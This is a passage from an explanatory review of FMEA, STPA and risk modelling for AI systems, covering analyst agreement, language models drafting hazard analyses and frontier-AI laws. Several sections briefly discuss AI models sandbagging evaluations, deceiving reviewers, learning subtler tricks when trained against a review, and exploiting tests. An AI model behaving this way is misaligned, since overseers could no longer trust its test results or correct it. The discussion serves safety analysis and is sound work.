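In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues accepted the method for cyber misuse but argued that every stage of it fails for loss of control, for three reasons. No established framework divides a loss of control into steps the way MITRE ATT&CK does for cyberattacks. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no past rate to start from. And tests of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) are too immature to provide inputs. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is an author of both this critique and the cyber models, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps.

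The first reason is the easiest to overcome, because researchers could agree on a set of steps. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a record of no events can still put an upper limit on the rate. Murray and colleagues use the recent absence of biological attacks in this way. But years of safe operation with weaker AI systems are little evidence of how safe stronger ones will be, so a limit based on one model does not carry over to the next.

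The third and most serious reason is that an AI system might deliberately do badly on a test. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if evaluations underestimate what models can do, the risk models built on them will all underestimate risk. They expect that a good estimate of this problem would outweigh every other number in the calculation.

### When the cause adapts to the defence

Unlike a corroded valve, an attacker may respond to a repair by trying another method. Suppose intruders make 100 attempts a month to get a false procedure into the plant's work orders, 80 through the search index and 20 through stolen passwords. If the plant closes the index to outsiders, a worksheet would show attempts falling by 80 per cent. But if the intruders redirect 60 of those 80 attempts to stolen passwords, 80 attempts a month remain, a fall of only 20 per cent.

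Closing the index can still be worthwhile. If one attempt in ten succeeded through the index and one in twenty succeeds with a password, successful attacks fall from nine a month to four. But the plant has to estimate what attackers will do next and how well the defences on the remaining routes will work. An occurrence rating therefore describes both the attack and the defence. An FMEA team normally re-rates only the row it has changed, but here it should re-rate every row the same attacker could use. Van hamme and colleagues' attack trees work better here because the attacker in them always takes the easiest remaining route.

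Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing emails, where an attacker's first 100 failures inform the next attempt. If each of 100 attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the chance of success starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent.

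Most risk models describe a single moment and leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. The cyber models do not cover defenders' reactions in any detail, on the reasoning that attackers adopt AI faster. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding defenders' responses to the models or simulating both sides, but either approach requires even more numbers that nobody has measured. An easier option is to keep the model simple and revise it when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack. These revisions require people with time to make them, and workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people.

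### Scoring deception

Touzet and colleagues' worksheet row for a deceptive model is a good test of scoring. They rate the failure as catastrophic, unlikely to occur and almost impossible to detect, and conclude that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies a large investment in further study.

On the ten-point scales, deception doesn't always get an extreme score. With severity and detection both at 10, an occurrence of 1 gives an RPN of 100, below the threshold of 125 in ASQ's packaging example. An occurrence of 2 gives 200, still less than the 252 for the plant's superseded procedure. An occurrence of 3 gives 300 and puts deception at the top. Deception's rank therefore depends on whether the team rates occurrence 1, 2 or 3, and the team has almost no evidence for any of these ratings.

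A low occurrence rating is also hard to justify when detection is poor. If reviewers can hardly ever detect deception, finding none is poor evidence that it is rare. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and its review would catch a deceptive model 5 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the 10 per cent only to about 9.5 per cent. A review that caught 90 per cent of deceptive models would lower it to about 1 per cent. Until such a review exists, the developer would do better to leave the occurrence column blank or enter a wide range than to write "low".

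Deception may also change in response to controls. If a developer improves the review and then trains the model against it, the training could favour subtler tricks, so a better control might change the rate of deception it is supposed to reduce.

The row still supports spending money on the problem because it combines catastrophic harm with poor detection, but the score adds nothing to that case. Elsewhere in the same paper, Touzet and colleagues recommend handling the worst AI outcomes differently, by combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They found that nuclear power, aviation and three other sectors all do this. They concede that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about models whose workings are so hard to inspect.

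### Leaving likelihood out

Leveson proposes doing without likelihood, as STPA does by assuming the worst case. For example, Carlucci and colleagues identify the hazard that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities. A developer can require them to match without first estimating how often a mismatch would occur.

This avoids the problem with the deception row, because an analyst cannot dismiss a hazard by scoring it 1. But a manager with a limited budget still has to choose which hazards to address. Touzet and colleagues add that decision-makers can use numbers to compare risks from different fields and weigh them against benefits. They also warn that people trust precise figures too readily.

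Supporters of STPA can reply that some choices need no probabilities. The plant's zero-pressure check works regardless of what caused the bad work order, while the revision check covers only one cause. If the two are equally effective and cost the same, the pressure check is better no matter how likely each cause is.

Other choices do need a judgement of likelihood, but a rough one will do. Suppose the manager can afford either the revision check or separate permissions for the index and the library, which guard against an intruder. If both would prevent the same injury at the same cost, the manager only has to decide whether a forgotten revision or a capable intruder is more likely. A few months of search logs would help estimate how often revisions are forgotten. The likelihood of an intruder is harder to estimate, but a range of guesses might all favour the same safeguard. If they don't,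 a better estimate is worth paying for.

The most defensible compromise is to use likelihood to decide which scenarios to address first, but never to drop a catastrophic one from the list. Leveson would probably still object that a scenario at the bottom of the list never gets any money. A plant could guard against that by reserving part of its budget for severe hazards whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

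### Forecasts that could be scored

Supporters and critics of likelihood ratings could settle much of this by writing down forecasts and checking them later. A common way to score a forecast is:

score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the plant lists ten failure modes, forecasts the chance that each will occur next month, and one does. A person who gave all ten a 10 per cent chance scores 0.09. Someone who gave 60 per cent to the one that occurred and 4 per cent to each of the others scores about 0.02. One month's result could be luck, but after two years the plant would know whether its FMEA team can tell frequent failures from rare ones or would do as well by assuming the same rate for every failure mode.

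Murray and colleagues propose similar checks for their risk models. They want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. One of their models also predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals both encrypt and steal a victim's data, once AI can complete every task on the BountyBench benchmark. They think security companies could see the rise in their own data. To make the prediction scorable, they would have to state the size of the rise and a deadline in advance. Even then, a rise could have other causes, because AI and criminal tactics are changing at the same time.

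Such a record can't directly test a forecast that a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance each year. But developers can test the estimates that go into the forecast, such as how often agents exceed their permissions, how many planted violations the monitors miss, and how long it takes to stop an agent. If forecasts of these figures are no more accurate than assuming last year's will repeat, Leveson's advice to leave likelihood out will look right for ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones.

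## How much do these analyses find, and do analysts agree?

Nobody can score a forecast for a failure that no analyst has listed. Before comparing scores, it is worth asking how good the lists are, and there are three ways to measure that:

- Completeness is the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds.
- Repeatability is how closely two teams agree when they analyse the same system.
- Usefulness is whether the findings improve the design.

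A method can do well on agreement between teams and badly on completeness, the share of real hazards that a team finds. Suppose the plant's maintenance assistant has 20 real hazards, and two teams each find 12 of them, including 8 that both find. Each team's completeness is 60 per cent, and they agree on 8 of the 16 hazards that either found. If both had found the same 12, they would agree perfectly, but each team's completeness would still be 60 per cent.

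The completeness of an analysis is the hardest thing to measure because nobody has a full list of the real hazards. Researchers usually compare one list with another, which shows only how much the analysts agree, or compare a list with incident reports.

### Two methods on an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of FMEA and STPA on AI. The researchers studied text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description, and ran one FMEA and one STPA at each of three stages. They gathered information through workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. One lead researcher carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

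| Stage | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter lets some sensitive data through | The team responsible for ethics sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | A new filter blocks most of the prompts users want |
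| A film-maker using the product | 11 | 9 | The film-maker picks an image that could harm some viewers | The client sends the requirements late |

Both methods produced 47 entries in total, but this is weak evidence of completeness because Rismani and colleagues describe the lists as illustrations and did not try to exhaust either method. For the training data, they applied STPA to only four of the six control actions in their diagram. They also did not count the findings the two methods shared.

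Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed before: a filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model could fail to understand artists from those groups. Only the STPA identified late or missing communication between teams as a problem. In one scenario, another team designed the output filter, so the product team never sees what the filter has blocked and sets the model's limits wrongly.

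This fits the usual view that STPA is better at finding problems between people, but some of the difference comes from which steps the analyst included. The film-maker's workflow had seven steps, including sharing storyboards with the client, but the FMEA covered only the three from entering a prompt to choosing an image. An FMEA of all seven would have had a row for the client. The FMEA of the training data listed the filtering steps but not the step in which someone decides what to filter. If it had included that step, the old prompt about a function that starts late would have pointed to the same delay.

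Having one analyst do both analyses removed differences in analyst skill from the comparison, but what the analyst learned from one could carry over to the other. The study also could not measure usefulness, because the researchers analysed a typical product whose design they could not change. Carlucci and colleagues' later study of a coding agent also relied on a single team, and it did not include FMEA or score its methods against known hazards.

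### Two methods on one braking system

Outside AI, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied the two methods to a car's collision avoidance system, with a different analyst for each. The system warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had long industrial experience, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

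The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst listed 21. Sulaman and colleagues merged the matches into a list of 30 distinct hazards. They report 13 in common, which is the number of FMEA entries that matched an STPA hazard. Two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA entries, so the merged list has 11 hazards found by both methods, 11 found only by STPA, and 8 found only by FMEA.

The hazards that only one analyst found are not trivial. Only the STPA covered three ways the car could brake unnecessarily, such as after a false signal from the collision controller. STPA's prompt about timing naturally leads analysts to these. Only the FMEA covered a failed switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the worksheet. It also included an attacker posing as a measuring device, which the STPA did not.

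The eight hazards that only the FMEA analyst found count against Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do, although a better STPA analyst might have found them too. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers had carried out or taken part in the earlier comparisons. One of those comparisons examined a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, and STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis. That is a success for STPA, but it doesn't show what an independent analyst would have found with either method.

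The two analyses differed more in the causes they listed than in the hazards. The STPA analyst listed more causes, especially late or missing messages between components, while the FMEA entries often listed only a software defect as the cause. The FMEA analyst found as many software hazards as the STPA analyst, contrary to what the researchers expected from the literature. Neither analyst found any hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

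The overlap also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. "Erroneous radar and camera" in the FMEA and "incorrect input from object detection system" in the STPA look like the same problem, but the researchers counted them as two. Counting them as one would raise the overlap from 11 of 30 to 12 of 29.

### Two teams with the same method

When different methods produce different lists, the cause could be the methods or the people using them. Comparing teams that use the same method helps to separate the two. In 2009, multidisciplinary teams at two English hospitals in the same NHS trust each ran an FMEA on how the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin were prescribed, given and monitored. Westgard (2012) sets out the results side by side in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, and the table below adds the braking study for comparison. The last column divides the number of shared entries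 by the number of distinct ones.

| What the analysts listed | First list | Second list | On both | Share of all distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital teams: failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Hospital teams: causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
| Hospital teams: recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |
| Braking system: hazards, FMEA and STPA | 21 | 22 | 11 | 37% |

Two teams using the same method agreed less than two people using different methods did. The systems are too different for a precise comparison, and there is more to disagree about in a hospital ward than in a braking system. But the figures suggest that when only one analyst finds a hazard, the method isn't necessarily the reason. If one hospital had used STPA, a reader might well have attributed the difference to the method.

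The teams also disagreed about priorities. None of one team's top five failures appeared to be a top priority for the other, and the second team's risk priority numbers totaled nearly four times the first's (4,518 against 1,165). *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* describes milder disagreement at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, where two teams sometimes gave the same failure different numbers.

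Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many failures the hospital teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it found 34 per cent of all failures, and that came to 50, then:

total failures ≈ (50 × 50) ÷ 17 ≈ 147

The two teams listed 83 distinct failures between them, an estimated 56 per cent or so of the total. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to notice the obvious failures and miss the same obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. Some of the listed failures, however, may never happen.

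### Lists checked against incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also compared the teams' lists with real incidents. They searched the trust's database for incident reports about the two antibiotics from January 2006 to January 2009, and found 22 within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them, or 59 per cent. This is close to the 56 per cent estimated above, but probably by chance, because one figure counts incidents and the other counts kinds of failure.

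Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, and the other two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported incident in the set, but neither team had a row for them. The first of STPA's four prompts, a command that nobody gives, leads directly to an omitted dose, as does "lose its output" on the Department of Defense's old list for FMEA. This is easy to see in hindsight, but it suggests that a short list of prompts would have helped the teams more than further discussion of the scores.

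The comparison shows that experienced staff can leave out a failure that colleagues have already reported several times. It does not show whether an FMEA can predict failures, because the incidents happened before the teams met. The teams could have avoided these omissions by reading the database first, and Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use sources beyond their own experience. Incident databases are also incomplete, because they contain only the errors that staff notice and decide to report.

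The researchers invited 56 other professionals to comment on the lists, but only three consultants replied. One pointed out that the teams had also left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. The teams agreed with one another, and with a researcher who observed the wards for two weeks, about the main steps of the process, but they disagreed about what could go wrong at each step.

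The drone-swarm wargame gave a similar result for deliberate attacks, since the defenders had anticipated about half of them, although both samples are small.

### Findings that change a design

An incomplete analysis can still be useful if the hazards it finds lead to a better system. Google's engineers have used STPA on software since 2020, and their accounts mostly discuss its usefulness. In an article on teaching the method, Google reports that developers usually design a system's commands with care but spend little or no time on the feedback. When a new team draws its control structure, the instructors often find that feedback is missing or inadequate, and the team begins to discuss how to improve the design.

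This claim is modest and believable because an engineer can compare the design before and after the analysis. The plant's supervisor similarly lacked feedback.

Klein (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, the summary of a conference talk by a Google engineer. Klein says that using STPA during design has prevented major incidents, and that in one project it exposed critical flaws that traditional methods had missed, saving months of rework. The flaws may well have been serious, but the number of incidents prevented is always a judgement made in hindsight, because no one can observe an outage that did not happen. The people making that judgement have usually just put a lot of work into the analysis, and they would need to estimate how likely each flaw was to survive testing, reach users and cause an outage before anyone noticed.

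Google could test the claim by giving analysts old design documents for services whose history they don't know, then checking whether they find the flaws that caused later outages. It could also compare outages in services whose teams used STPA with outages in similar services whose teams did not. That comparison could be biased, since teams that volunteer for a safety analysis may be more careful in other ways.

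Earlier analyses at Google missed some loss scenarios, so Klein's workshop slides (USENIX, 2025) overstate the output of STPA when they describe it as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can suffer a loss. Google's instructors found that two days was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because beginners struggled to choose the right level of detail. Two beginners who choose different levels will draw different diagrams and look for different unsafe control actions, so repeatability is likely to be a problem for STPA as well as for FMEA.

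### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive. Even a small system with 20 control actions could need as many as 320 loss scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that passes the repetitive steps to a language model (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*). A person still defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, and reviews everything the model writes.

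In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o was given a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then marked each one.

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

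A reviewer would have had to remove 11 of the 50 unsafe control actions. Two earlier evaluations cited by Raeisdanaei and colleagues found that only about half of such output, or less, was correct. The newer system had the advantage of processing the whole control structure at once, while one of the earlier systems processed a single control action at a time.

The near-perfect score for loss scenarios is much less convincing. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. That leaves 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54 per cent, that were useful for the system under analysis.

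Other sample scenarios have little substance. "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity" includes no unsafe command, mistaken belief or missing feedback, and could appear on any FMEA worksheet. One unsafe control action in the samples links a failure to engage automatic braking with aircraft flying too close together, although the brakes are used on the ground. An engineer skimming a long list could easily accept an entry like that because it has the right format.

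The model did better at finding links between losses and hazards. Across 75 pairs from five of the handbook's examples, it found every link the handbook gave. It also suggested extra links, a few of which the handbook should have included. For example, the handbook had not linked the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss defined as injury to a patient or bystander. Language models may be more useful for checking a finished analysis for missing links than for writing one, since an engineer can quickly accept or reject each suggestion.

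These figures measure how much of the model's output was right, but not how many unsafe control actions it missed. The handbook is also public, so the worked example may have been in the model's training data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect STPA to suit language models better than FMEA does, because STPA's steps are more systematic, but they did not try FMEA. An FMEA test would need to check the model's ratings as well as its rows, and the hospital teams' scores show that a human standard for those ratings would be hard to find.

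### Running STPA on the analysis tool

A language model that drafts safety analyses can cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to their own AI analysis tool. They treated the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on duty as controllers, and looked for unsafe control actions such as sending out a report that still contains errors. They used these to derive eight rules for running the tool, including logging every call to the model and treating any system description from outside as untrusted. Another 21 rules cover how the model should write an analysis.

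The tool is designed to prevent a common source of omissions, which is skipping a type of unsafe control action without explanation. Once the model has proposed a control structure, ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also proposes the controllers and their commands. If it leaves out the plant's document controller, the software will create no entries for that person, and the analysis will still look complete.

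Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the same model was run repeatedly, the number of entries usually varied by 12 per cent or less. The lists were therefore more consistent in length than the hospital teams' lists, but only as long as everyone uses the same model. A model may also leave out the same hazards every time, even if its lists are consistent in length.

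Nobody checked how many of the 183 were correct. At three minutes each, an engineer would need about nine hours to review them, nearly as long as the 10 to 12 hours a complete analysis took in the image-generator study. When one model's answers were cut short in eight places, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and kept a log. An engineer who did not read the log could think someone had considered those hazards and ruled them out.

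The researchers then had the tool analyse a description of itself, to see whether it would arrive at the same rules. Two strong models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4) together covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and its smaller version, covered 12 writing rules and three operating rules. Problems with the measurement weaken this evidence that stronger models make better analysts.

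The models did not have to discover the 29 rules, because their instructions already contained them all. But they were not simply copying, since the operating rules hardly ever appeared when the tool analysed the hardware systems. Over three runs, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight rules without any instructions and 3.0 with the full set. However, a program counted a rule as covered when it found certain keywords, which favours long answers. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded the description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the weaker pair's score rose from three to eight. They acknowledge this, and also report that an earlier result disappeared when they repeated it. They also say that practising safety engineers have not yet scored the same analyses.

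The writing rules had a clearer benefit. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented references, skipped types of unsafe control action and overconfident conclusions. The 21 rules raised the share of responses that were fully safe under their marking scheme from 10 to 80 per cent. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. An organisation that uses a language model for hazard analysis should therefore give it detailed instructions for the task and have someone check its responses, since one in five still fell short in this test.

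The tool can also compare lists from different models, which raises the same matching problem as the braking study. An early version compared the labels on the entries and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words worked better, and matching by meaning raised agreement on the same lists by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Any figure for agreement between analysts, human or model, needs to come with the rule for what counts as a match.

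### The experiment that is missing

A fair test would give several independent teams the same AI-enabled system, assign them different methods, and compare their lists with later incidents. Each of the studies above has some of these features. The braking study had separate analysts, but only one for each method. In the hospital study, separate teams all used the same method, and their lists were compared with past incidents.

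The plant could host such a test with twelve teams, six using FMEA and six using STPA. All would get the same documents, access to staff and number of hours. Each team would also analyse a second system with the other method, so that a strong team would not make one method look better than it is. A few more teams could work with a language model or with no formal method. Teams with no formal method should be included because experienced people with an afternoon and a whiteboard may find most of what either method finds.

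Westgard quotes an average of 96 staff hours for a hospital FMEA, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. At that rate, twelve teams that each worked on two systems would need about 2,300 staff hours, which is considerable but not unreasonable.

A useful finding prevents the incident that would have confirmed it. If the plant reads the lists and repairs the search index, nobody will see Revision 3 cause a dangerous work order. The plant could instead seal the lists and run the assistant alongside the existing process for a year, while technicians keep following orders written by people. Engineers would record every mistake in the assistant's drafts, and no one would act on them. An independent safety reviewer would need to read the sealed lists at the start and step in if any described an existing danger to the plant.

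This arrangement would miss some of the hazards that STPA and FRAM are meant to find, such as a supervisor who gradually stops reading the orders. One way to include them would be to have supervisors review the assistant's drafts as if they were real, with known errors added occasionally.

At the end of the year, judges would match the incidents with the lists. Someone would first have to rewrite all the entries in one style, because an opening like "the supervisor does not provide" shows that an entry came from STPA. Each team should rank its findings, and the judges should count only the first 30 or so. Otherwise a team could win by listing everything it could think of, and a language model would win easily. Severe incidents should count for more than duplicate work orders, but a single year would probably include few or no severe incidents, so the test would provide little evidence about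 catastrophes.

The most useful result might be how much teams using the same method differ. If two STPA teams differ from each other as much as an STPA team differs from an FMEA team, the choice of method matters less than each method's supporters think, and the plant would do better to pay for a second, independent team than to argue about which method the first should use.

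## Will developers do the analysis and keep it current?

A company can pay for a second team only if it has already agreed to pay for a first. It also has to keep paying, because each change to an AI-enabled system can make part of the analysis wrong.

### What practitioners expected in 2022

Detailed evidence of how people in the AI industry see these methods is four years old. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participants then described how they might apply each to a system they had assessed.

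Participants thought FMEA and STPA would both bring useful order to their work. Many were somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, and participants were good at naming failure modes, but some thought it would be hard to divide a model into separate functions. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses, but they found it unfamiliar, expected it to need more cooperation between teams, and wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. They worried about using either method on a model with no defined use or with a great many uses.

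Most of the obstacles they described would hinder any method. Companies reward product teams for launches, and the people who find a risk may lack the authority to get it fixed. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. A research scientist said it was very difficult to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which is the second step of STPA.

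First impressions formed in five minutes are weak evidence about the methods but better evidence about the companies. The interviews also show a need for training. In their summary of FMEA, Rismani and colleagues say that a detection rating of 10 means staff are most likely to detect the failure. This reverses the usual scale, so a team that followed their summary would give higher priority to failures that are easily caught.

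Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study of eight practitioners, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The reasons included weak incentives, the industry's pace and teams' tendency to underestimate the work. Since then, engineers have applied ML FMEA to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and Google's engineers have taught STPA to their software teams. Some developers will therefore do the work, although vehicle makers and companies that run large online services already employed safety or reliability engineers.

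### What leading AI developers describe

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius looked at how leading AI developers said they identified hazards in 2025. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method. A workshop with the right people may find many hazards, but an outsider cannot tell which parts of the system they never discussed.

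The frameworks mostly consist of "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk analysis, not its result. The score does not show who would use the capability, against whom, or what would have to happen before anyone came to harm. They found that public examples of such scenarios usually covered a single field, such as cyberattacks, and did not trace the full path from hazard to harm.

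In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined newer documents, including that year's version of Anthropic's policy. They concluded that the industry's approaches to managing risk still barely addressed how people, organisations and software affect one another, and they found duties with no named owner. Public documents are incomplete evidence, however, because a company may analyse its risks carefully and keep the analysis private. Mylius recommends that developers at least name their method in their frameworks, which would take very little effort and let outsiders ask better questions.

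### What the rules require

California's SB 53 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, protections, outside assessors, safety incidents and the company's own use of its models. The law does not require FMEA, STPA or any other particular way of finding hazards.

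SB 53 requires a company to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and normally to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The company chooses how to make those assessments. The law covers only catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An injury to one technician at the chemical plant would fall far below that threshold, and the plant's operator does not train models large enough for the law to cover.

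New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers the same ten topics. The New York State Senate's text requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, which might lead some to name a method. But a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague. If it promises a full STPA before every release, it could be penalized for skipping one, but it could hardly break a promise of "expert review."

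Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the laws of the three states as largely harmonised. From January 2028, however, the Illinois law, SB 315, will also require an annual third-party audit. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes this as an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company held its workshops without judging whether the experts found the important hazards. Under a federal bill drafted in July 2026, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed reviewers would assess whether the framework is adequate. That is harder to judge, and the reviewers would need an agreed standard.

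The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a systematic analysis. Touzet and colleagues report that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks. The researchers define risk modelling as mapping the path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. STPA would supply the paths but not the likelihoods. FMEA would rate each failure, but a team would have to connect the failures into a path.

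Technical standards could eventually bring hazard analysis into California's and New York's laws, because both states ask companies how they incorporate national and international standards. But Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. They add that IEC 63187, a standard in development that applies to any technology, does not appear to address all the challenges of advanced models. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, so it would not cover a chatbot or a coding agent.

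The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance for organisations. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions as govern (assign responsibility and control changes), map (understand the context), measure (test and monitor) and manage (reduce the risks). A company could use FMEA or STPA for the mapping, or neither. In a 2026 draft, NIST added a four-stage method for evaluating AI systems. Evaluators set objectives, design tests for the context, take measurements and question the evidence, but they still need to know which hazards to test for.

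Touzet and colleagues point out that regulators in mature industries often require risk modelling, and they outline one way to do the same for AI. Developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system. Governments would first have to decide how much risk to accept, and none of the three state laws sets such a limit.

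### How a change makes an analysis wrong

A company that does a careful analysis in January may have a different system by March, and Pan and colleagues warn that its earlier test results may then no longer hold. A hazard analysis can become outdated in a less obvious way, because it also depends on assumptions about people. In the plant's worksheet, for example, the detection rating for a superseded procedure is based on the assumption that the supervisor reads each work order. A new language model that writes more confident prose could lead the supervisor to read less carefully, and the worksheet would not show the change.

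The changes in this table are illustrative.

| Change at the plant | What it puts in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new language model | Tests of the old model, and the supervisor's sense of its usual mistakes | The worksheet rows for the model, and a check of how many planted errors the supervisor catches |
| The engineering manager rewords the standing instructions | Tests of when the assistant refers a question to a person | Those tests, including questions it should not answer |
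| The document controller loads manuals for a new type of pump | Search results, and any assumption about the number of valves | The rows for retrieval, and the unsafe control actions that mention valves |
| The plant lets the assistant order spare parts | The control structure, which has no such command | The diagram, then the four types of unsafe control action for the new command |
| The supervisor takes on a second plant | Every control that relies on careful reading | Detection ratings, and scenarios in which the supervisor misses an error |

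The last change involves no software, so a company that looks only at its software releases would miss it. Somebody has to tell the analysts when jobs and workloads change.

Systems that modify themselves are harder to handle because no engineer decides when they change. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change the system keeps as a repair. The operator would give it a version number, have someone independent test it, and compare failures before and after. A person would confirm any change with serious consequences. Pan and colleagues also warn that a higher test score may only mean that the system has found a way to exploit the test.

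### Deciding when to look again

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case, a short document, before giving a system more autonomy. It records what the system is for, the conditions it will work in, what counts as a failure, how to measure failures, the test results, the monitoring plan, the limits of the evidence and the events that require a review. For the maintenance assistant, the function would be to draft work orders from current procedures, and one failure would be any draft based on a superseded procedure. The last entry might require a review whenever the model, index, permissions or approval duties change.

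The American laws have weaker triggers. Under the text in GovBuddy, a developer must review its framework at least once a year, explain what would cause it to update the framework, and decide when it has modified a model enough to require a new public report. These duties concern the framework and the model, so a company could give its internal coding agent access to more systems without triggering any of them. The next summary of internal risks should mention the new access, but that summary could come up to three months later.

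Operators also need ways to detect unannounced changes. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for unusual inputs, tool errors, contradictions in the assistant's memory, and changes in how often it declines to answer or is overruled by a person. To measure the controls, they would track how many dangerous actions monitors miss, how many false alarms staff must handle, and what share of unsafe actions is blocked before affecting anything outside the system. Some of these signs are ambiguous. If the supervisor overrules the assistant less often, the drafts may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped reading them.

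Choosing an alarm threshold means accepting either more false alarms or slower detection. Suppose the assistant normally has a 95 per cent chance of answering each of the document controller's twenty Monday test questions correctly, independently of the others. The table compares two rules for starting a review.

| Start a review after | Chance of a false alarm each week | Chance of noticing in one week that accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent |
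|---|---|---|
| 3 or more wrong answers | 7.5% | 79% |
| 4 or more wrong answers | 1.6% | 59% |

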